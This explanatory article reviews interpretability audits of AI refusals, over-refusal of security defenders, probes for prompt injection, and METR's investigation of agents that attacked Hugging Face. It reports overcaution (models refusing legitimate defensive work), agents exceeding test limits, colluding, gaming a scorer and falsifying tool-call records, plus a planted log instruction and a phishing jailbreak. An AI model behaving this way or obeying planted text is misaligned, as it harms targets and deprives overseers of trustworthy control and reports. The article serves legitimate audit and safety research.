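With 33 answers in each group, the differences of one and three refusals could easily be chance, but the fall to eight is too large for that. It suggests that refusal in Phi-4-mini depends on heads spread over several layers, and that removing the gate alone seldom prevents it. Frank didn't test a group of ten random heads, though, so general damage to the model may account for part of the fall. Altering a mixed group of 26 heads had less effect, leaving 14 refusals, so the choice of heads matters more than the number.

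In Gemma-2-2B, altering all the heads Frank had identified together reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated check. Kompella and Mahajan had a similar result in Sarvam-30B, where editing the heads they had identified left the refusal rate between 0% and 6%, compared with 3% before. Many of those answers were cut off before the model reached a decision, which weakens the test.

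Frank also checked whether an internal score could replace reading the answers. The score was the change in the total activations along the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. Across all the altered versions of Phi-4-mini, it correlated with refusal at 0.43. Once Frank removed the average differences between versions, the correlation was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. The score could therefore be used to compare how much different alterations weakened refusal, but not to predict which requests an altered model would refuse. Most of the versions refused nearly everything or had few refusals to compare, so the estimate is rough. Still, an auditor who has to explain one refusal should check the model's answer as well as the internal score.

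Maps of the components behind refusals can also help people evade them.

### Backup components

An ablation may change nothing because a backup component takes over. Suppose component A is active on harmful requests and causes a refusal. Component B stays inactive while A is active, but causes the refusal if a request is harmful and A is off.

| Test | Result | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
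| Remove A | Still refuses | A doesn't matter |
| Remove B | Still refuses | B doesn't matter |
| Remove A and B | Answers | At least one of them matters |
| Copy A's activation into a harmless request | Refuses | A is sufficient |

Interchange tests don't fully solve this problem. Replacing A's activation with the one it has on a harmless request switches A off, so B takes over and A's necessity is zero. Only the sufficiency test reveals A's role. Frank's combined score for Qwen3-8B multiplies necessity by sufficiency and treats negative values as zero, so a head with a perfect backup would score zero however sufficient it was.

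In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find such backups in two open-weight models. They searched for sets of features whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search produced 110 features, but 77 were inactive on the requests where they had seemed to matter.

Llama stopped refusing about 600 of 861 requests when the researchers removed both active and inactive features, but only 372 when they removed just the active ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the number fell from about 280 to 103. Removing a feature that stays inactive should have no effect, but at least in Llama, many of the inactive features appear to act as backups. After the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the backup features they examined became active on the standard tokens that surround a user's message. Removing the same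 number of random active features instead had no effect on refusals in Llama and changed only five answers in Gemma.

The exact features are less certain than the pattern. Prakash and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values shared only about 30% of their features. Many of the features also had labels about punctuation or programming, which wouldn't help explain a refusal to a user.

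Redundancy also occurs in tasks other than refusal. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) found that Llama 3 models contain several small groups of heads that can each perform a given task, and that one head's role depends on the others. An auditor should therefore test heads in groups as well as individually, but testing every group is impossible because even ten heads form 1,023 possible groups, and each additional head roughly doubles the number.

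### Is interchange the only reliable audit in large models?

Frank extended the search to twelve models from six developers, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The interchange test identified a candidate gate in every model, with necessity between 1.0% and 8.4%. But ablating a single head often had a much smaller effect in the larger model of a family.

| Model family | Parameters | Largest ablation effect (change in *L*) | Necessity of candidate gate |
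|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion → 9 billion | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion → 32 billion | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 billion → 14 billion | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion → 72 billion | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the ablation effect was 58 times weaker in the larger model. In an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Frank concludes that at scale "interchange is the only reliable audit". This claim no longer appears in the current version of the preprint, and the evidence doesn't support it.

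The two columns aren't directly comparable because the ablation effect is an absolute change in *L*, while necessity is a percentage of the gap *G*. If *G* is smaller in a larger model, the ablation effect can shrink while necessity stays the same. Expressing both as percentages of *G* would make them comparable.

Size also explains the ablation results less well than the four pairs suggest. Mistral-7B's effect was 0.015, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's. Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.382, ten times that of Llama-3.2-3B. Frank left the two Llama models out of the comparison because they belong to different generations, but the 70-billion-parameter result shows that ablation can have a clear effect in a very large model.

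Finding a candidate head in all twelve models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For this survey, Frank chose the head with the highest sum of necessity and sufficiency in each model. This rule always produces a candidate, and it doesn't require both values to be positive. The candidate also depends on which heads are shortlisted. In Llama-3.3-70B, the original screening method led to a head with 1.3% necessity, and a different method led to one with 2.0%.

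Above all, nobody knows which heads control refusals in a model with 72 billion parameters, so the results of interchange can't be checked against a known answer. Frank removed gates and measured the effect on later heads in only three models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Frank did not run this test on the other nine models or check their actual refusals. The survey is a single-author preprint. A replication by another group that shortlisted more heads and also tested heads in groups would be more useful than adding a thirteenth model.

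Interchange is still useful because it can show that a head carries information about a particular request, which ablation can't. The sufficiency test can also reveal a component that has a backup. Frank's conclusions rest on several methods because each ranked the heads differently.

### When a new version replaces the model

An audit of one version may not apply to the next. Across three generations of Qwen, Frank found that successive versions shared at most two of their top 20 heads. The low overlap partly reflects how engineers number heads. Head 7 in layer 22 of one model has no particular connection with the head of the same number in a model Alibaba trained separately, so a similar mechanism could reappear under different numbers. Either way, an auditor has to search for the heads again in each new version.

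Refusal counts alone would have given a misleading picture of these changes. On 24 sensitive prompts, refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to 0% in both Qwen3.5 models. An automated judge's rating of how far the answers followed the government's line rose from 2.62 in Qwen2.5 to the maximum of 5 in Qwen3.5. By refusals alone, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 would have looked almost the same, and both would have looked more open than Qwen3, even though Qwen3.5's answers were rated the most slanted. According to the abstract on the ICML site, behavioural benchmarks registered no change while the circuit moved. That is roughly true of refusal counts between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, but not of the slant in the answers.

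Some of the apparent movement between versions may come from the choice of prompts. When Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120, the candidate gate in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27, although the model hadn't changed. But the most important amplifiers in Qwen3-8B stayed the same on three sets of prompts. To measure this uncertainty, an auditor could split the prompts in half, run the search on each half and compare the two lists of heads. The auditor could attribute a difference between versions to the update only if their lists differed by clearly more than the lists from the two halves did.

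## Security defenders refused by safety filters

Frank compared each political question with a control of the same structure. Requests from real users don't come in matched pairs, so it is harder to tell which part of a request led to a refusal. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders study the same malware and security holes that attackers use, and describe them in the same words.

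*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They studied three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned competition, so every refusal was a false positive if judged by harm.

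### Counting refusals

The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. By task, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

These counts come from software that labelled an answer a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm unable to", "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A helpful answer that called a suspicious file potentially malicious would therefore count as a refusal. Such wording is presumably more common in answers about malware than about logs, so the labelling may explain part of the gap between tasks.

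Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had labelled 50% of them as refusals, while the human majority counted 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of answers. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the software found refusals in only 12.2% of the full data, so the 200 answers can't have been typical. The figures imply that the software was wrong about 35 of the 100 answers it labelled as refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. At those rates, it would have wrongly labelled about 102 answers in the full data as refusals and missed about 105 real ones. The overall rate would then be about right, but comparisons between tasks or wordings could be quite wrong.

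### Why attack words may not be the cause

Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 attack-related words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The second group consisted of different requests, not neutral rewrites of the first, although Campbell and colleagues call it semantically equivalent. Students who write "payload" are usually doing different work from students who ask about logs. The word "exploit" was also part of the rule that assigned requests to vulnerability assessment.

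To see how this could produce a similar ratio, suppose a model refuses 40% of malware requests and 10% of all others, whatever their wording.

| Task | Attack words? | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Yes | 80 | 32 |
| Malware analysis | No | 20 | 8 |
| Other tasks | Yes | 40 | 4 |
| Other tasks | No | 960 | 96 |

The model refuses 30% of requests that contain attack words (36 of 120) and 10.6% of those that don't (104 of 980). The first rate is 2.8 times as high as the second, although the words themselves have no effect on whether the model refuses.

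Attack words couldn't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a word, and that about 254 of the 291 refused requests did not. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One given only the attack words and statements of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than chance. One given embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole text, reached 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond more to similarity with harmful content than to particular words. But embeddings reflect both topic and wording, so this result doesn't separate the effect of one from the other.

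The effect of mentioning authorisation is also uncertain. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had these mentions removed, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed roughly the same. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, the models might have answered some of them on a second try without rewriting, since their responses vary. Rerunning the original requests would show how many.

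Requests that combined attack words with authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the same calculation gives only about ten such requests.

### Four versions of each task

A controlled test would write every task in four versions, as in this invented example, with the same file attached each time.

| | Attack word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | "I'm on the team defending this server. Explain what this payload does." | "I'm on the team defending this server. Explain what this file does." |
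| Not stated | "I've been working on this server today. Explain what this payload does." | "I've been working on this server today. Explain what this file does." |

The second row also has an opening sentence, so that length alone can't explain a difference in results. Security experts should confirm that all four versions ask for the same work. The tester should run each version several times and have people judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

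Suppose the refusal rates are 30% and 12% in the top row, and 24% and 14% in the bottom row. The attack word adds 18 percentage points with a statement of authorisation (top row) and 10 points without one (bottom row). Because the tasks are the same in every cell, their difficulty can't produce these gaps. If the 2.72 ratio came entirely from the choice of tasks, the left and right columns would have about the same rates.

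The test should also include tasks that a model ought to refuse. Otherwise, a filter that lets through everything labelled "authorised" would score very well, even though attackers could get past it by typing one sentence claiming authorisation.

In an open-weight model such as Llama, the auditor can then run interchange tests on pairs that differ only in wording, to see whether the activations for "payload" contribute to a refusal. The same tests on authorised and unauthorised versions would show whether the model uses the statement of authorisation, and whether that statement makes a refusal more or less likely. The paired texts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

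### Filters outside the model

When a commercial AI system refuses a request, the cause may lie outside the language model, where an auditor inspecting the model's internals would not find it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, seven of them closed, on 430 tasks involving software with known security holes. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 99.5% were blocks by the provider's filter or fallbacks to another model, rather than the language model itself declining.

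Each task had three parts: find and explain the vulnerability, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real), and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take someone towards an attack. The researchers counted all explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, and counted everything else as risky.

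Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, including those rated safe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at the lower end of the range, refused only five of the 430 requests for an explanation, so nearly all its errors were refusals of harmless proofs of concept. A company might deliberately choose to refuse all proofs of concept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at the upper end, also refused almost half of the requests for an explanation, which is harder to defend.

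Experts do not always agree on which tasks are safe and which are risky. Pairs of experts gave a task the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

The researchers also carried out part of the four-version test. They added an opening to 50 tasks that described a course assignment, a benchmark, defensive work or an authorised test for a client. Three of five models barely changed. Opus 5.5 complied with fewer safe requests under every opening, with its rate falling from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, with its rate falling from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. So stated context doesn't affect all systems in the same direction. Each model had only one run per task, and no version had a neutral opening of similar length, so some of these changes could be due to chance or to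 the extra text.

### Erasing a concept from a detector

In concept erasure, an auditor finds and removes the subspace (a set of directions in the activations) that encodes a concept, then observes how the decisions change. Deleting only a probe's direction may leave traces of the concept elsewhere. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible.

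For a yes-or-no concept, the formula given in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) can be written as

*h*′ = *h* − *c* × [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*]

where *μ* is the average of the activations *h*, Σ records how they vary together, and *c* lists each activation's covariance with the concept. Afterwards every covariance with the concept is zero. A more flexible classifier may still be able to recover the concept, so erasure doesn't prove that later layers can no longer use it.

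In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector looks for beacons, the regular signals that malware sends from an infected computer to its operator. The detector has two activations. The first, *n*, is 1 for traffic from an unfamiliar network, and the second, *t*, is 1 for regularly timed traffic. Each is 0 otherwise. The detector computes 2*n* + 2*t* and flags anything above 1.5. For simplicity, all regularly timed traffic here is malicious and all other traffic is harmless.

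The auditor wants to erase *n*. The formula replaces *n* with its average, 0.5, and also removes whatever part of *t* could be predicted from *n*:

*t*′ = *t* − *β*(*n* − 0.5)

where *β* is the share of unfamiliar traffic that is regular minus the share of familiar traffic that is. If the auditor fits the formula to data in which beacons are equally common on both networks, *β* is 0. If 90% of the unfamiliar traffic and 10% of the familiar traffic are beacons, *β* is 0.8.

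| Traffic | Original score | After erasure, *β* = 0 | After erasure, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 0 | 1 | 1.8 (flagged) |
| Unfamiliar, harmless | 2 (flagged) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Familiar, beacon | 2 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) | 3.8 (flagged) |
| Unfamiliar, beacon | 4 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) | 2.2 (flagged) |

Suppose the auditor tests the detector on 50 connections of each kind. Before erasure, it catches all 100 beacons and raises 50 false alarms. With *β* at 0, erasure eliminates the false alarms and the detector still catches every beacon, which shows that network identity was causing the false alarms.

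With *β* at 0.8, the detector still raises 50 false alarms, but they now come from the familiar network. An auditor who checked only the total would conclude that network identity didn't matter. The erasure also weakens the evidence for beacons from the unfamiliar network, and the detector would miss them at a threshold of 2.5.

The auditor has to count true detections as well as false alarms, separately for each group, because an erasure that stops all false alarms by disabling the detector is no use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses variants meant to avoid this problem. One preserves the covariance between the activations and the correct label, and another imposes the constraint separately within each class of the task.

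Cyber Intelligence House, a security company, describes such an audit of a beacon detector built on a Nemotron language model. The detector had raised false alarms about a new partner's network. According to the company's post, erasing information about location and network ownership sharply reduced the false alarms while preserving most true detections. But the post includes no counts, dataset or code, so it is better read as a proposal than as evidence that the audit worked.

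### Inside malware and vulnerability classifiers

Little has been published on the internals of security classifiers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) notes that earlier phishing detection systems mostly interpret a prediction after the model has made it. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much each attention head contributes to the decision of a classifier that blocks malicious queries.

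The most thorough audit concerns scripts in PowerShell, a language that Windows administrators and attackers both use. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026), Fetterman, of Cisco's security group Talos, compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which has extra training on security material, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with the same architecture. The test used 293 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts that shared suspicious commands, so the presence of a command couldn't show which script was malicious.

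Patching four attention heads in layer 12 of Foundation-Sec reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" by about 81%, but changed the verdict on only 87 of the 293 pairs. The same layer and an early head also influenced Llama's verdicts. Fetterman concludes that the security training reshaped an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

On 74 of the pairs, Foundation-Sec was more accurate than Llama (100% against 95.3%) because it made fewer mistakes on harmless scripts. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts so that they looked different but did the same thing, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153, while Llama missed none. An audit that tested only ordinary scripts would have favoured Foundation-Sec and overlooked this weakness. In at least some of the misses, the heads in layer 12 still responded to the malicious content, but other computation reversed their effect.

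Fetterman also tried to predict such weaknesses without writing any evasive scripts. He replaced the tokens of a suspicious command with a neutral average and measured the change in the model's confidence that the script was malicious. Replacing one download command lowered Llama's confidence but raised Foundation-Sec's, as if the command's name had counted as evidence that the script was harmless. Foundation-Sec did miss all four scripts in which Fetterman replaced this name with its standard abbreviation, though it caught those in which he changed only the capitalisation. Its other 15 misses involved commands that the test hadn't singled out, so the test can suggest which commands to check first but can't rule out weaknesses in the others. Fetterman also chose only pairs that the classifier had initially judged correctly, so the study doesn't explain its false alarms on ordinary scripts.

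A detector may also flag something because of what is missing. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-2-2b judged 472 C and C++ functions. They found attention heads that responded to safe coding patterns, and argue that the model calls code vulnerable when these heads are inactive. If so, a list of active features might contain nothing that explains the flag. Removing layer 11 reduced detection of vulnerable code from 100% to 6%, but removing a whole layer can damage many abilities. Silencing 20 selected neurons in layer 7 halved detection, which is more specific evidence.

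### What each mistake costs

Security teams make a similar choice when they sort alerts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the vast majority of alerts don't correspond to threats that need action, and the first stage of review closes or escalates each one. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used language models for this first review in a simulated company. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed the alerts for 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, if there were 990 false alarms and 10 attacks, analysts would have 99 false alarms left to read but would not see three or four of the attacks.

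The attacker also writes part of the input, and the model dismissed more attacks when Canale placed cover stories in fields that an attacker could control. A log entry that calls a large transfer an approved backup may be true, but the approval is recorded elsewhere. The same applies to a student who writes "I'm on the blue team". A model that accepts such claims will help any attacker who makes one, but ignoring them would mean refusing some defenders.

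Canale's remedy was to limit what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it was very confident. With these limits, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated worlds, but it dismissed four attacks in three new worlds. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types that were not used to tune it.

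For a filter on requests, the costs can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, *M* the extra harm an answer would do in that case, and *R* the cost of refusing a defender. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* > *R* / (*M* + *R*)

Let *M* be the harm from answering a malicious request and *R* the harm from refusing a legitimate one. If *M* is 99 times *R*, the filter should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. If *M* is 4 times *R*, the cut-off is 20%. Much of the argument about cautious filters is about how large *M* is.

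In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues, though not in these terms, that *M* is small because attackers can use open-weight models that rarely refuse. He thinks *R* is large because defenders can't recover the time they lose when a model refuses during an attack. His main example is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. When the company asked a commercial model to help investigate, the model refused, and the company had to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Bianco advises security teams to monitor refusal rates and keep a fallback model ready.

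CyberDualEval supports part of this argument. Its three open-weight models rarely refused, and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks the researchers could check. But the study also gives a reason for caution about some requests. When the researchers gave the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a proof of concept with the highest risk rating and asked it for a working exploit, it succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without the proof of concept. A filter that blocks such help therefore withholds something useful from attackers who have no other source. That doesn't justify refusing to provide the lowest-rated proofs of concept, which only show that a bug exists, or explanations of insecure code.

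*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by their likely harm, their benefit to defenders, their technical complexity and how often legitimate users make them. This would help with requests whose content is mostly defensive, but not with a request for a working exploit, which an authorised tester and a criminal might phrase identically. For such cases, Campbell recommends that authorisation come from the surrounding system, not from text in the prompt. For example, a competition could register its students' accounts in advance, but a small company that discovers a break-in at night may not have registered anyone.

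## Agents: why a model called a tool, complied or stopped

Unlike a filter, which scores one text and returns one result, an agent makes a series of choices. Each choice depends on the agent's earlier steps, the text its tools have returned, the tools it may use and the software that carries out its tool calls. The model's activations at any one step capture only part of this process.

### One alert, eight steps

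Suppose a company's security agent reviews an alert about a computer that sent out a lot of data overnight. The agent can search logs, close the alert or escalate it to a person. An outsider who controls the computer has planted a line in its log that calls the transfer an approved backup and tells the reader to close the alert. The agent reads the log at step 3. At step 5 the software replaces the conversation with a summary the model wrote, which mentions "a scheduled backup". At step 8 the agent closes the alert.

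The model may have closed the alert because it obeyed the planted instruction, or only because it believed the claim about the backup. It may have had another reason, such as that most alerts of this kind are harmless. Or it may have tried to escalate at step 7, lacked permission, and taken the only option left.

An auditor who examines only step 8 won't find the planted line, because the summary has replaced it. An interchange test at that step might correctly trace the closure to the words "scheduled backup" without revealing the attacker behind them. To test the planted line, the auditor has to delete it at step 3 and let the agent continue from there. Agents often choose differently on identical runs, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the agent closes the alert in 16 of 20 runs with the line and in 5 of 20 without it. If the line never prevents a closure, it accounts for about 11 of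 the 16, or 69%. The auditor can then say only that the line probably caused this closure.

Such reruns require detailed records.

| What to log | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at each step, with the source of each part | Whether the planted line was still there, and where it came from |
| The model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
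| The available tools and permissions at each step | Whether the agent could have escalated |
| The model's full output, including any written reasoning | What it tried to do and what reason it gave |
| The call the software executed and the tool's reply, stored where the agent can't edit them | Whether the action matched the model's choice |
| Scores and thresholds of any classifiers | Whether a filter blocked or changed a step |
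| Activations, or the means to recompute them | Which components carried the line's influence |

Only the last row concerns the model's internals. Storing every activation would take enormous space, but an auditor with the model's weights and the exact text can recompute close approximations.

Changing the text a model receives can reveal a lot about its behaviour, even without examining its internals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. It attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rates may differ on real systems. In a subset of runs, Astra always considered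 the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning but often went beyond them anyway, so recognising the limits didn't determine its response, just as recognition didn't determine the response to Frank's political questions.

### Tracing one output with an attribution graph

The auditor could examine the model's internal computation at step 8 by building an attribution graph for a single output token, such as the "close" in a call to close the alert. The process has four stages.

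The auditor begins by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder uses the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. The difference between the predicted and actual output goes into the graph as an unlabeled error node. With these errors added back, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on this input.

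Next comes the tracing. The software holds fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the rescaling between layers. The influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then a simple product,

*f*ₛ × (*M* *d*ₛ)·*e*ₜ

where *f*ₛ is the activity of *s*, *d*ₛ is its direction, *e*ₜ holds the weights that determine how active *t* becomes, and *M* stands for the fixed operations that carry activations from one to the other. These influences add up. Suppose a feature for "approved backup" has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature for "harmless activity", while one for "large transfer at night" has an activity of 3 and a connection of −0.2. The later feature receives 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 from them, and may in turn raise the score of "close".

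The full graph can have thousands of nodes, so the software estimates how much each one affects the output, directly and through other nodes, and keeps the most influential ones. This pruning makes the graph readable but can hide many weak influences that matter together.

The pruned graph is still a hypothesis, because the software computed it with substitute components and held attention fixed. The last stage is to test it by changing the activity of the relevant features, letting later layers respond and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

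Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* applies the method to security. The main text covers two prompts, chosen from many because they seemed to suggest interesting research, and an appendix adds two more. In one prompt, the open-weight model Qwen3-4B received a document containing an instruction to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square and to begin with "OK". The model refused when asked directly. When the instruction was in the document, the two most likely first tokens were "OK" and "I" (the start of a refusal). The model partly complied but avoided describing the events.

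Tripling the activity of a group of features labelled "regret" produced an outright refusal. Doubling the activity of five features active at the word "OK" in the document made the model describe the events. These interventions confirm that the features can change the response, but not how much they contributed at their normal strength, because both interventions increased their activity. Setting the features to zero would test that, and scaling five unrelated features would show whether any large increase in activity has a similar effect.

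The graph also left much of the computation unexplained. Its completeness score was 0.87, which by the usual definition means that about 87% of the influence arriving at its nodes, weighted by their importance, came from features or input tokens rather than error nodes. Its replacement score was 0.45, so less than half of the influence from input to output passed entirely through features. The scores can differ this much because errors can enter a path at any step. If each step kept 87% of the influence, about half would remain after five steps. Zenity Labs found that some graphs had clear features near the input and near the output but no clear connection between them.

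When a document contains planted instructions, the auditor often wants to know why the model treated them as if the user had written them. Attention brings that text into the computation, but the attribution graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the planted line.

The other prompt in the main text was a jailbreak that led Gemma-2-2B to write a phishing email. Features related to cyberattacks and illegal activity were active although the model complied. Zenity Labs suggests monitoring such features but reports no intervention on this prompt, so the features may have had no effect on the answer. Neither example involved a tool call. Zenity Labs also warns that the replacement may become less accurate as prompts grow longer, which would be a problem for an agent that has read thousands of lines of logs.

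### Probes for malicious input

A probe could check the log at step 3, before the agent acts on it. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, researchers at Zenity appended a 29-token classification instruction. The software adds it to a temporary branch of the conversation, reads the activations at the instruction's last token and discards the branch, so the agent's response doesn't change.

They trained probes on three open-weight models using 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. To simulate unfamiliar attacks, they left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probes on it. The table shows the share of malicious prompts caught at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, averaged over the nine datasets.

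| Model | No added instruction | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |

On Llama and Gemma, the labels A and B, which had no stated meaning, improved the overall ranking of prompts about as much as the meaningful labels did, by roughly 3 to 4 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. At the strict threshold, the meaningful labels did better than A and B, which on Llama did worse than no instruction. A developer who compared only AUROC could therefore have picked an instruction that made the deployed probe worse.

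Three of the nine datasets consist of prompt injections, the kind of attack in the invented alert. Even with the malicious-or-benign instruction, the probes caught only 30.5% to 31.6% of these injections on Llama, 3.8% to 26.8% on Gemma, and 0.5% to 24.0% on Qwen. On one dataset, adding the instruction lowered Qwen's rate from 14.9% to 0.5%. The overall averages therefore overstate how well the probes would protect an agent from planted text. The researchers call any extension to records of tool calls a conjecture.

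False alarms also accumulate over an agent's run, as they do over the windows of a long text. If a run contains 50 harmless texts and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 39% of such runs will have at least one false alarm. A system that stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt many ordinary tasks.

Even a correct flag doesn't explain what the agent did next. The probe reads activations that the model computes as it prepares to classify the text, on a branch that the software then discards. The probe's score could be the same whether the agent obeys the planted instruction or ignores it. To explain the action, the auditor has to study the activations on the branch where the agent acted.

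### How METR investigated the Hugging Face incident

The largest public audit of agents' decisions relied mainly on what the agents wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face during a hacking test in July. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

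OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Activations weren't among their main sources. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't query it or replay one of its decisions with a message removed.

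METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. An AI analyst labelled the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the peak hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
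| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The AI analyst judged the main one to be understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR notes that these two were often hard to separate and that it didn't check the labels carefully. This makes the ranking of motives less certain than the finding that agents cared about the scorer, for which the evidence is strong.

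Written reasoning also showed why the agents made elaborate efforts to fake a legitimate solution when they had already worked out answers that would have passed. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a belief that would have been hard to infer from their actions alone. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

The transcripts are also evidence that the agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test, because agents often acknowledged that their actions were out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns seldom stopped them. In one case where they did, an agent that wanted to email a stranger for access to a private dataset asked the board for consent, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain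 access). Both agents contributed to that decision, so an explanation based on the activations of only one would be incomplete.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. Investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. The agents didn't seem to disguise their reasoning, which openly described their plans to fake the records. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of their reasoning, but isn't sure.

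To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had six days and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It made errors, including overlooking a large amount of data. It also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so its summaries may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

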